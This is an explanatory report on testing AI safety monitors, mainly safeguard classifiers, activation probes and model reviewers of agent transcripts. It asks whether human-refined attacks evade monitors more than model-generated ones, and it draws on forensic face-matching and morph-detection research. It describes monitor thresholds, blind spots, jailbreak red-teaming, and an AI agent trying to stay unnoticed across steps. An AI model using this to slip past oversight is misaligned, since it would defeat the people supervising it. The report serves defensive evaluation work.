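# Attacks on Safety Monitors by People Working with AI, and How to Test for Them

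## What safety monitors are and why the source of test attacks matters

A safety monitor is an automated system that scores text, images or actions for danger and flags any whose score passes a threshold. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use monitors to stop people from getting help with weapons or computer crime. They also use monitors to catch unauthorised actions by their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other software. Systems that check passport photographs for tampering, or essays for machine-written text, also use a score and a threshold.

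Developers test a monitor by attacking it. Authorised attacks meant to find a system's weaknesses before others do are called red teaming, and language models now do much of this work. But a real attacker may be a person who uses a language model as an assistant while planning the attack, discarding weak drafts and editing promising ones themselves. If a monitor misses more of these attacks than fully machine-written ones, a test that uses only machine-written attacks will make the monitor look safer than it is.

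### Three kinds of monitor

Safeguard classifiers are programs that learn from labelled examples to sort the text passing between a user and a model into harmful and harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a set that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The "exchange classifier" reads the user's prompt, then judges each part of the model's answer against the conversation so far as the model writes it. An earlier version judged answers in isolation, so a harmful answer could look innocent. The exchange classifier is itself a language model and takes a lot of compute to run, so a later version screens all traffic with a smaller classifier and passes only about a tenth of it to the larger one. Anthropic trained these classifiers on synthetic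 examples.

Activation probes are small classifiers that take a language model's activations as input. The model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Because the model has to compute these anyway, a probe needs very little extra computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes at Google DeepMind to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes did about as well as language models given the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini.

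Researchers now have a reason besides cost to use probes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's researchers worry about losing the ability to catch problems by reading what a model writes, because more of its thinking now happens outside the text. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

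Model reviewers are language models that read the record of an agent's work (its messages, commands and results, and often its written reasoning) and judge whether something went wrong. The records are too long for people to read in full. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the evaluation group METR investigated a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR spent roughly $400,000 running AI models to get through the evidence.

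OpenAI runs a reviewer of this kind over its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the reviewer was then built on GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigned a category and a severity level, and sent suspicious cases to people. Over five months it covered tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 drew alerts of moderate severity, many of them because of deliberate red teaming, and no real session reached the highest level. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a larger system that combines the reviewer with activation probes, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and human responders. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call AI monitors the main oversight of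 the agents that developers use internally.

### Scores, thresholds and two error rates

Whatever a monitor reads, it usually outputs a number. A probe typically gives a value between 0 and 1, while a model reviewer may give a suspicion score that the developer defines in words. For example, the monitor's instructions in *Back to Basics* (2026) define 100 as certainty that the agent did something unacceptable, 0 as certainty that it did nothing suspicious, and 50 as having no idea.

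The threshold turns the number into a decision. Two rates describe how good the decisions are. The detection rate is the share of attacks the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a developer who wants to catch more attacks with the same monitor must accept more false alarms.

Developers tend to set the false positive rate first, because harmless use vastly outnumbers attacks. Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations and 100 attacks a day. At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor raises 10,000 false alarms a day. Even if it catches 75 of the attacks, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is for a real attack. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot use.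 Their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds with a formula that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

A false positive rate means little, though, without a description of the harmless cases it was measured on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity, which superficially resemble attacks. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, allowed their probe at the company Reflection AI to flag up to 5% of a deliberately challenging set of harmless records. That 5% can't be used to rank the probe against Anthropic's system, with its rate of 0.05%, because the two figures describe different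 traffic.

Some monitors cannot reach a low false positive rate. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested language models as monitors of agents' individual steps and found this problem with Sol 6.1, which often gave the maximum score of 100. On one set of tasks, it either gave a score of 100 or refused to answer, which the study counted as 100, for between 4.6% and 11.9% of harmless steps. A threshold cannot separate cases with the same score, so no threshold could bring the false positive rate down to 2%, let alone 1%.

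An example with invented numbers shows why the source of the attacks matters. Suppose a monitor's scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To flag only 1% of harmless cases, the developer must set the threshold at 2.33. Suppose also that scores for model-generated attacks, which an AI model wrote with no human editing or selection, follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The monitor catches 75% of these attacks. If people then refine the attacks until their average score falls to 2, the threshold stays the same because it depends only on the harmless cases, and the monitor catches just 37%.

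The size of the loss depends on how strict the developer is about false alarms:

| False positive rate | Threshold | Detection rate, attacks averaging 3 | Detection rate, attacks averaging 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 91% | 64% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 75% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 46% | 14% |
| 0.05% | 3.29 | 39% | 10% |

With a lenient threshold, the monitor's detection rate for refined attacks is about two thirds of its rate for the others. With the strictest threshold, it is about a quarter. To bring the detection rate for refined attacks back to 75%, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 1.33 and accept false alarms on 9% of harmless cases. All of these figures follow from the assumed bell curves. Real scores seldom fit such neat curves, and real monitors may separate attacks from harmless cases far better or far worse.

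The AUC (also written AUROC), a common measure of a monitor's quality, would show much less of the damage. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores above a randomly chosen harmless case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In the invented example, the AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.92 while the detection rate halves, because the AUC averages over every possible threshold and the detection rate is measured at the single threshold a deployed monitor uses.

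The same problem occurs with real probes. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) examined cases where a developer updates a language model but keeps the old probe and threshold. The false positive rate shifted while the AUC changed little, and checks on the AUC missed most of the harmful shifts. Comparing two sources of attacks therefore requires detection rates at a stated false positive rate.

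### Why developers use model-generated attacks

People can sort the alerts from real use into true and false ones, but a missed attack raises no alert. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it could not yet measure with confidence how many cases its reviewer missed in open-ended real traffic. The reviewer did flag every incident that employees had reported separately, but that is a modest standard, since employees report only what they notice. To estimate a detection rate, developers need a set of known attacks.

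Language models can supply labelled examples in bulk. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on more than a million labelled pieces of agents' records, which came from an automated red-teaming system, outside vendors and use of the company's model. A language model cut each record into pieces and judged every piece through a fixed series of questions about the company's policy. No human team could plausibly have labelled so much at that level of detail. In some of the test runs, a language model also simulated the computer system under attack, so the researchers could cover settings that would have been expensive to build.

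Cheap attacks need not be feeble ones. Against 100 harmful objectives picked at random, the automated attacker of Alfano and colleagues got the company's model to comply on 84%, with an attack budget of 256 queries for each objective. (An attack budget is the time, money, attempts, feedback and knowledge of the defence that an attacker has.)

Ready-made labels are a large part of the appeal of having a model write attacks, but they are less reliable than they look. The target may refuse, leaving a record that contains a harmful request followed by a harmless answer, which is why Alfano and colleagues labelled the pieces separately. They also left a piece unlabelled whenever the judging model's possible answers led to different verdicts. This keeps doubtful labels out of the training data, but it also excludes borderline cases from the test score, and a careful attacker would presumably aim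 for those cases.

The probe's detection rate was 93.1%, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text, with both monitors set to flag at most 5% of harmless records. The probe, unlike the text monitor, was trained on data from the same pipeline, so some of its lead may come from familiarity. A separate check replayed recorded attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Counting the probe's flags as blocks reduced the estimated share of attacks that succeeded from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the probe was absent when the attackers wrote their attacks, so they had no chance to adjust to it.

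Much of the available software also favours automation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 23 resources for red teaming and related evaluation, 18 of which could run tests directly against a model. More than half of those 18 used AI to score the results, and none provided explicit means for people to do the scoring. CSET concluded that these tools often put scale and speed ahead of human control. It also pointed out that every tool has a built-in threat model, an assumption about who attacks, how and why. A tool that sends thousands of machine-written attacks represents one kind of attacker rather well but hardly represents others.

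The two sources of attacks are not fully separate in practice. Alfano and colleagues gave their automated attacker a catalogue of tactics and started some of its runs from vendor-supplied material. Here, a human-refined attack is one that a person has planned, edited or selected with help from an AI model. People who design an automated attacker influence its output as a whole, but they do not judge whether each attack is good enough.

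### Three claims about human-refined attacks

The worry that people working with AI can evade monitors contains three separate claims, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

The difficulty claim is that monitors catch human-refined attacks less often than model-generated ones at the same threshold, whatever the cause. The one direct comparison for monitors of AI agents, the 2026 workshop paper *Better Attacks for Better Monitors*, found that a frontier monitor's safety score was 27 percentage points lower on human-seeded attacks than on model-elicited ones. The difference is large, but it comes from a single test setting.

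Anthropic's experience, by contrast, suggests that automated attackers can rival a crowd of people. In February 2026 the company set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met the goal in October, after comparing an automated red-teaming system it had built with the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. However, the goal concerned the total each side found, and an automated system can make up for less skill by trying more attacks. A classifier could therefore still catch a larger share of the automated attacks than of the human ones.

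The team claim is that a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. Testing it requires three groups of attackers with equal attack budgets: people without AI, AI without people, and the two together. Many studies include only two of these groups. If people with AI beat AI alone, that supports the difficulty claim, but the people might have done just as well without AI. This difference matters to a developer deciding whom to hire for a red team and what to give them.

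The tuning claim is that the gap arises because developers tuned the monitor on model-generated attacks. The tuning set is the examples a developer uses to train a monitor or set its threshold, and attacks can affect the monitor at either stage. In the invented example, the threshold came from harmless cases alone, so the attacks could affect the monitor only through training. By contrast, Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced false alarms against missed attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their first-stage classifier low enough to flag the vast majority of their own red-teaming examples. A model reviewer that works only from written instructions may have no attacks in its tuning set. If such a reviewer also misses more human-refined attacks, tuning on model-generated attacks cannot be the cause.

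The refined attacks described above might have averaged 2, while the model-generated ones averaged 3, because they resemble harmless cases so closely that any monitor would struggle. Or the monitor might have learned to react to habits of machine writing that were common in the attacks it was trained on, and a person's edits removed them. The scores would be the same either way, but the remedies differ. Adding more human-refined attacks to the tuning set should help a good deal if the monitor relies on those habits, but perhaps not much if the attacks are hard for any monitor to detect.

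A monitor's results on types of attack missing from its training data are not enough to show how tuning affects what it catches. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe caught 91% of short attack prompts curated by cybersecurity experts, a type included in its training data, but only 58% of attacks reworked by a language model, a type that was not. This fits the idea that monitors miss unfamiliar attacks, but the probe also caught 98% of attacks built with known jailbreaks, which were missing from its training data too. Nor did the experts' involvement make the test harder, since the prompts they curated were plain requests and the probe caught more of them than of the reworked attacks. To isolate the effect of tuning, researchers have to change the tuning set, keep the monitor's design and false positive rate the same, and test both versions on fresh attacks from each source.

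## Forensic face examiners paired with a recognition algorithm

Forensic face examiners judge for police and courts whether two photographs show the same person. Their work has allowed a careful test of the team claim, that a person with a machine does better than either one alone. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave the same difficult image pairs to examiners, four other groups of people and four algorithms. Averaging one examiner's ratings with the best algorithm's scores gave more accurate results than averaging two examiners' ratings. The gain came from averaging judgements made separately. People who combine their own judgement with a machine's usually do much worse, so an attacker with an AI model may not gain in the same way.

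### People and algorithms on the same test

The 57 examiners came from five continents and do slow, rigorous comparisons that can support testimony in court. The 30 reviewers also have professional training, but they work faster and mostly help generate leads. The 13 superrecognizers have exceptional natural ability with faces and no formal training. The controls were 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces, and 31 students. Everyone except the students had three months to complete the test and could use their own software tools. The students took it in a single session without those tools, which may partly explain their lower scores.

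Each person rated each pair from −3 (strong support for two different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person), and the algorithms produced similarity scores. The AUC here compares the scores of same-person pairs with those of different-person pairs.

| Group | People | Median AUC | Share scoring above the 95th percentile of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% |
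| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% |
| Superrecognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | |

The algorithms were all neural networks dating from 2015 to 2017. From oldest to newest, they scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, so in two years algorithms improved from the level of a typical student to slightly above that of a typical examiner.

Individual scores varied widely around the medians. Every group of face specialists included at least one person who scored below the median student, and every group except the students included someone who made no errors. The best algorithm scored higher than 73% of the specialists but lower than 35% of the examiners. A laboratory that picked an examiner at random could get someone much better or much worse than the algorithm.

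Phillips and colleagues then combined judgements by simple averaging, a method often called fusion. For groups of people, they drew members at random, averaged their ratings for each pair and computed a new AUC. The median AUC reached 1.0 with four examiners or three superrecognizers. Ten students together reached 0.88, which was below the AUC of a typical examiner working alone.

Each human-algorithm pairing averaged the examiner's rating with the algorithm's score, rescaled to the range of the human ratings. One examiner with the best algorithm had a median AUC of 1.0, significantly better than two examiners. One examiner with either of the two middling algorithms did about as well as two examiners. The weakest algorithm did not improve an examiner's accuracy, and adding the second-best algorithm to an examiner paired with the best one did not improve accuracy further.

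### A perfect score on 20 pairs

The test contained only 20 image pairs, 12 of the same person and 8 of different people, because examiners had said they were willing to compare that many in three months. The AUC therefore summarises 96 comparisons, each between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. The best algorithm got 92 of them right, for an AUC of 0.96. An AUC of 1.0 means that all 12 same-person pairs scored above all 8 different-person pairs, and a single comparison in the wrong order would have lowered it to 0.99.

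A judge can therefore be imperfect and still get a perfect score. If scores follow bell curves, a judge whose true AUC is 0.99 would order all 20 pairs correctly about six times in ten, and one whose true AUC is 0.98 a little under half the time. Having 57 examiners does not solve this problem, because they all saw the same 20 pairs and each of their combined scores included the same 20 numbers from the algorithm. If those pairs happened to suit the algorithm, every combination benefited.

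The pairs were also selected for difficulty. The researchers started with 9,307 photographs of 507 people and screened them using older algorithms, students and examiners working under a time limit. They took 8 of the final 20 pairs from a pool on which leading algorithms of 2006 had failed completely. This made the test hard enough to separate experts, but the scores are weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

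The test is also too small to show how a combination performs at the strict thresholds that developers set for safety monitors. With 8 different-person pairs, one judge's false positive rate can only change in steps of 12.5 percentage points. Pooling the examiners' ratings gives a finer measure of their most confident errors. They gave the top rating to 0.9% of different-person pairs and the bottom rating to 1.8% of same-person pairs. Phillips and colleagues found that averaging reduced such errors further, and that one specialist with the best algorithm again did better than two specialists.

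### Why averaging helps, and when it hurts

Suppose two judges are equally accurate. A judge's separation is the gap between the average scores for same-person and different-person pairs, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. Averaging the two judges' scores leaves the gap unchanged but reduces the variation, because one judge's error sometimes offsets the other's. If their errors have correlation r, the variance of the average is (1+r)/2 times that of a single judge, so the separation grows by a factor of √(2/(1+r)).

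If scores are normally distributed, an AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09 standard deviations. If the two judges' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging their scores raises the separation to 2.95 and the AUC to about 0.98. At r = 0.5, the separation is 2.41 and the AUC is about 0.96. At r = 1, the judges make the same errors, so averaging does not improve the AUC.

Some of the observed gains fit this formula. Two reviewers together had a median AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.87 for one, which is what the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.2. But pairing superrecognizers raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.98, when the formula allows only 0.91 even for independent errors. The group was small, and its ratings may not have been normally distributed. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports that superrecognizers' ratings cluster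 at the confident ends of the scale, while examiners use the whole scale. When two people who rarely express doubt disagree, their average lands near the middle, which signals uncertainty that neither rating showed.

The formula also suggests why a machine can be a better partner than a second person. Two examiners with similar training may find the same pairs difficult, while an algorithm may make errors on different ones. Phillips and colleagues give this explanation, but their main result is weak evidence for it, since the best algorithm was also more accurate than the typical examiner. The 2016 algorithm is better evidence, because it improved an examiner's results about as much as a second examiner did, even though its AUC was only 0.76.

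When one judge is much weaker than the other, averaging their scores can give a worse result than using the better judge alone. If both sets of scores vary by the same amount, averaging helps only when the weaker judge's separation is more than √(2(1+r)) − 1 times the stronger judge's. This cut-off is 0.41 for independent errors and 0.73 at r = 0.5. The weakest algorithm's separation was about 0.32 times the typical examiner's, so averaging should cause a slight loss, from 0.93 to 0.92, which is consistent with the finding that adding this algorithm did not help. A weighted average would avoid the loss by giving the weaker judge less influence, but choosing good weights requires knowing how accurate each judge is.

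Pairs of people who talk to each other show a similar limit. *A new measure of group decision-making efficiency* (Hsieh, Fifić and Yang, 2020) found that pairs doing visual detection tasks outperformed their better member when the two had similar sensitivity. It also describes an earlier experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, in which pairs outperformed their better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity was at least 0.4 times the stronger's. This is almost exactly the cut-off for independent errors.

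Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, tested whether the same rule holds for people and machines. Their main data came from 73 people, including 27 face examiners and 32 students, who had judged 84 image pairs. The machine's AUC on the same pairs was 0.947. The closer a person's accuracy was to the machine's, the more it helped to average their judgments (the correlation between the accuracy gap and the benefit was −0.90). People could be up to 0.092 less accurate than the machine and still improve the combined result. When the researchers averaged everyone with the machine, about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the machine alone.

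Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues also reanalysed the 20-pair test from 2018, this time with all 184 participants. The machine alone scored 0.958. Averaging each participant's judgments with the machine's gave a median of 0.969 but a mean of 0.944, because a minority of weak judges pulled the mean down. Using the machine alone in place of the weakest judges raised the mean to 0.975. The researchers chose the cut-off for replacing people from the same data they used to measure the benefit, so a new group would probably gain less.

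How much a partner helps also depends on the cases. Both papers cite the same 2015 publication as the source of the network in the 84-pair test and the weakest algorithm in the 2018 study. The network scored 0.947 on the 84 pairs, which was better than most people, but it scored 0.68 on the other test's 20 harder pairs and was no help to an examiner there.

### People who see the machine's answer

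The examiners in these studies never saw the algorithm's scores. In practice, a passport officer often sees the algorithm's answer before making the final decision. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) tested this arrangement in five experiments with members of the public. Participants first judged 84 pairs of faces unaided, then another 84 with or without an algorithm's answer on the screen. The real algorithm made no errors on these images, so the researchers reversed its answers on a few of the pairs it had scored as closest.

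In the first experiment, the algorithm was right on 97.6% of pairs, and participants knew this. Its help raised their accuracy from 75% to 83%, while a control group stayed at 75%. Another group, which saw the algorithm's similarity score as well as its verdict, reached 87%, still far below the almost 98% they would have scored by copying every verdict. Participants overruled many of the algorithm's correct answers and accepted many of its wrong ones. They often failed to correct it even in an experiment that placed its errors on pairs most people find easy.

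These participants differed from the examiners in skill as well as in procedure. Their unaided separation was 1.67, against 3.96 for the algorithm. That ratio, 0.42, is right at the point where averaging stops helping, even if errors are independent. By the formula, averaging graded scores of the same quality would have given a separation of about 4.0 with independent errors and 3.3 at r = 0.5. The participants combined the two judgements in their heads and reached 2.34, so lack of skill does not explain the whole shortfall. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, compared the same data with statistical models of collaboration, and the results matched some of the least efficient models.

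Having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer does not protect them from its errors. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people gave a first answer, saw the algorithm's, and then gave a final one. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, while the algorithm alone scored 92.3%. They were much more likely to switch to its answer after a guess than after a confident judgement, which is sensible, but when the algorithm was wrong, their final answers were still less accurate than their first ones.

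Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave participants the real output of an algorithm that was right on all 160 pairs, and told them it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier tests. Nobody matched its perfect score, and every mistake they made meant disagreeing with a correct answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an earlier verdict shifted people's judgements by a similar amount whether they believed it came from a computer or a person, so mistrust of computers is unlikely to fully explain how people use such advice.

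The same pattern appears in tasks other than face recognition. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

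The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the machine. In one experiment they discuss, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In the same experiment, people spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

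The results also depended on the kind of task. The combination did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner on decisions, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 better on creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content such as text or images. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks was not, since it was based on only 34 results and had a confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.48. The experiments also predate today's language models, which need much less help with writing. If an AI now writes better than the person working with it, the gain may have shrunk or become a loss.

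*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and suggests that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. With such feedback, the human–AI combination did better than the better partner alone by 0.12 standard deviations. Without it, the combination did worse by 0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies that explained the AI's answers, where the combination did better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.

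### From examiners to attackers

Like a safety monitor, a face examiner scores cases that someone else has produced, so the fusion results apply most directly to defenders. When a monitor sends a suspicious case to a human reviewer, the reviewer can record a score before seeing the monitor's, and the developer can combine the two with a fixed formula. The experiments with face-matching software suggest that much of the benefit would be lost if the reviewer weighed the two scores instead. The formula would help only if the reviewer's accuracy was reasonably close to the monitor's.

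A person and a model cannot average two attacks the way an examiner and an algorithm can average two ratings of a photograph. Averaging their estimates of how likely each draft is to get past the monitor could help them choose among drafts, but it would not improve the drafts themselves.

Writing an attack is closer to the creation tasks in the meta-analysis, where human-machine combinations seemed to do better. But refining an attack also involves deciding which drafts to keep and what to change. A person can overrule a good machine in these decisions, as happened in the passport-style experiments, and weaken the team by discarding a draft that would have worked. People who use software to search for a classifier's mistakes resemble attackers more closely than face examiners do, because they also have to find or make the cases that fool it.

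Attackers may also get feedback, which most of the experiments did not provide. A person attacking a public chatbot usually learns at once whether it refused, and can learn over many attempts which of the assisting model's suggestions to trust. An attacker learns much less when a monitor flags the attempts silently. The experiments on human-AI teams might therefore understate what a practised attacker can do against a public chatbot, though the evidence for the effect of feedback is still tentative.

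The largest difference is that an attacker may need only one success. Suppose a person and a machine attack the same target separately, with chances p and q of success. If the outcomes are independent, both fail with chance (1−p)(1−q), so at least one succeeds with chance 1−(1−p)(1−q). With p = 20% and q = 30%, that chance is 44%. Including a weak judge can make an average less accurate, but adding a weak attacker can't lower the chance of success below the better partner's own.

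As with averaging, the gain depends on how often the two partners fail on the same cases. The combined figure stays at 30% if the person succeeds only against targets that the machine also beats, and rises to 50% if the two never succeed against the same target. A person who succeeds less often than the machine can therefore still be valuable to a red team if they succeed against different targets.

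However, the formula compares two attempts by the team with one by the machine, which favors the team. With two independent attempts of its own, the machine would have a 51% chance of success, more than the 44% it reaches with the person's help. But repeated attempts by one machine may be far from independent. If the machine always beats 30 of 100 targets and never beats the other 70, a second attempt adds nothing, while a person who beats a fifth of all targets, regardless of how the machine does, would be expected to add 14. Counting successes target by target, with equal attack budgets, would show whether people contribute anything beyond extra attempts.

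A flagged attempt may also lead to a ban or a shutdown. If the first one does, the second partner never gets to try, so the attacker's best option is to start with the stronger partner. An AI agent doing a long task under a monitor may face the opposite of the one-success rule, because it has to avoid detection at every step. If it has an 80% chance of escaping notice at each of five independent steps, it has only a 33% chance of completing all five unnoticed.

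Pooling separate attempts also differs from refining an attack together. A person might turn a failing draft into a success that neither partner could have managed alone, or might spoil a draft that would have worked. The formula for separate attempts covers neither possibility, but it gives researchers a baseline. In the example, the person and the machine work separately, make one attempt each, and between them succeed against 44% of targets. If they work together on two attempts per target and succeed against clearly more than 44%, collaboration has improved on pooling separate attempts.

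## Detectors of morphed passport photos and images retouched by hand

A morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two or more people. Software makes the blend, and a person may then retouch it to hide the flaws. Not all morphing software uses AI, but software and people divide the work as they do in a human-refined attack. Researchers have tested detectors on morphs with and without retouching. Retouching made little difference in the comparisons that come closest to isolating its effect. Detectors failed far more often on morphs from unfamiliar software and on images that had been printed and scanned.

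### One passport for two people

If a morph of two people's faces gets onto a genuine passport, both may be able to travel on it. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, explain that a border officer will see that the photo resembles whoever presents it, and that face recognition software will usually match it to either person. Someone the police are looking for could therefore travel under the identity of an accomplice with a clean record. A check for forgery would find nothing wrong, because the passport is authentic.

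The risk depends on how a country collects its photos. *Robust Face Morphing Attack Detection Using Fusion of Multiple Features* (Singh, Venkatesh and Ramachandra, 2023) reports that Scandinavian countries photograph applicants in booths, most Asian countries accept printed photos, and Ireland, New Zealand and the UK let people upload a photo when they renew. Taking the photo under official control removes most of the threat. Nobody knows how common morphs are, because the known cases were found during ordinary border and immigration work.

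Face recognition software from leading developers makes far fewer errors on ordinary photos than it did seven years ago, but morphs fool it almost as often as before. Mei Ngan of NIST, the US standards institute, presented these results at a workshop in May 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*.

Agencies therefore need separate detectors, which come in two kinds. Single-photo detectors examine only the suspect image for traces of manipulation, such as inconsistent skin texture. Two-photo detectors compare the suspect image with one known to be genuine, typically a picture taken at the border. A passport office handling a new application often has only the submitted photo, so it can't use a two-photo detector.

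### Familiar and unfamiliar software

NIST has tested morph detectors since 2018 on images that it keeps from their developers. In August 2025, it summarised the best results at a false positive rate of 1%. Single-photo detectors caught up to 100% of morphs if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software, but their detection rate could drop to well below 40% on morphs from unfamiliar software. The best two-photo detectors caught between 72% and 90%, and their detection rates varied much less between morphing programs.

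These figures were still broadly current in May 2026. The leading two-photo detector that Ngan used as an example at the workshop caught about 72% of morphs at the same 1% false positive rate, and single-photo detectors still had trouble with new types of morph. A passport agency may need a lower rate, however, and the ranking on NIST's *FATE MORPH* page now uses 0.3%.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar software was even wider in the early tests. Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, found that single-photo detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false positive rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of a set of 2,464 morphs made with software that used techniques developed at the same university. The Bologna detector missed essentially all morphs from a public website.

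The website morphs help show whether detectors miss morphs because they are unfamiliar or because their makers were skilled, since making these took little skill. Anyone could use the tool that produced them, and many had flaws visible to the naked eye, yet the best single-photo detector in the 2020 report missed 99% of them. NIST also had the Manual set, 323 high-quality morphs that people had made by hand with commercial software. Slides from NIST show that in September 2019 all four detectors then on the chart, three single-photo and one two-photo, missed essentially all of these too. A test of the Manual set alone might have suggested that skilled people had beaten the detectors, when the detectors were also failing on crude morphs.

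Results on the Manual set have since improved a great deal. *FATE MORPH*, the software company Neurotechnology's undated summary of its results in the NIST evaluation, compares its single-photo detector with the most accurate competitor. At a false positive rate of 1%, the competitor missed 35.7% of the Manual set and Neurotechnology's detector missed 96.6%. At a rate of 10%, the competitor missed 4.9% and Neurotechnology's detector missed 71.5%.

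Handmade morphs are not always the hardest to detect. A detection rate of about 64% on them is well above the rates single-photo detectors can fall to on morphs made with unfamiliar software. But results on the Manual set don't isolate how much the human work affects detection, because the set also differs from NIST's automated sets in its source photographs and morphing software. Some developers may also have trained their detectors on morphs from similar commercial software.

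Printing and scanning a morphed photo takes no skill and can defeat a detector. Many countries accept paper photographs and scan them, and this process alters the fine detail that single-photo detectors rely on. *The Impact of Print-Scanning in Heterogeneous Morph Evaluation Scenarios* (Neddo, Blasingame and Liu, 2024) reported that printing and scanning could raise a single-photo detector's miss rate by up to 96.12% if its training had not included such images. In the 2020 evaluation, Ngan and colleagues printed and scanned some of the morphs that the Bologna detector had been good at catching, and its miss rate rose by 49% (presumably percentage points). Most of the other detectors flagged nearly every scanned photo as a morph, including the genuine ones.

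### Automatic and manual finishing

To measure what a person adds, researchers need morphs that differ only in how they were finished. *Morphing Attack Detection* (Raja, Ferrara and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest large-scale example, the EU-funded SOTAMD benchmark. The researchers photographed 150 people, matched them into 75 pairs and produced 5,748 morphs with several programs. Software alone finished 2,928, and people retouched the other 2,820. The images stay on a server at the University of Bologna, where developers can submit detectors for testing but can't see the test set.

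The benchmark's main measure is the equal error rate, which is a detector's error rate at the threshold where the share of morphs it misses equals the share of genuine photos it wrongly flags. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing. The measure makes detectors easy to compare, but it doesn't show how many morphs they would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

Raja and colleagues had expected manual finishing to make morphs harder to detect, and found only a minor difference. They published a detailed breakdown for six two-photo detectors on one group of digital morphs. The equal error rates below follow from the percentage differences they reported:

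| What the detector compares | Automatic finishing | Manual finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Features from a face recognition network | 1.95% | 1.96% |
| The traveller's face with what remains after subtracting it from the suspect photo | 8.3% | 8.9% |
| Skin and image texture, block by block | 31.3% | 32.2% |
| Positions of facial landmarks | 32.3% | 34.2% |
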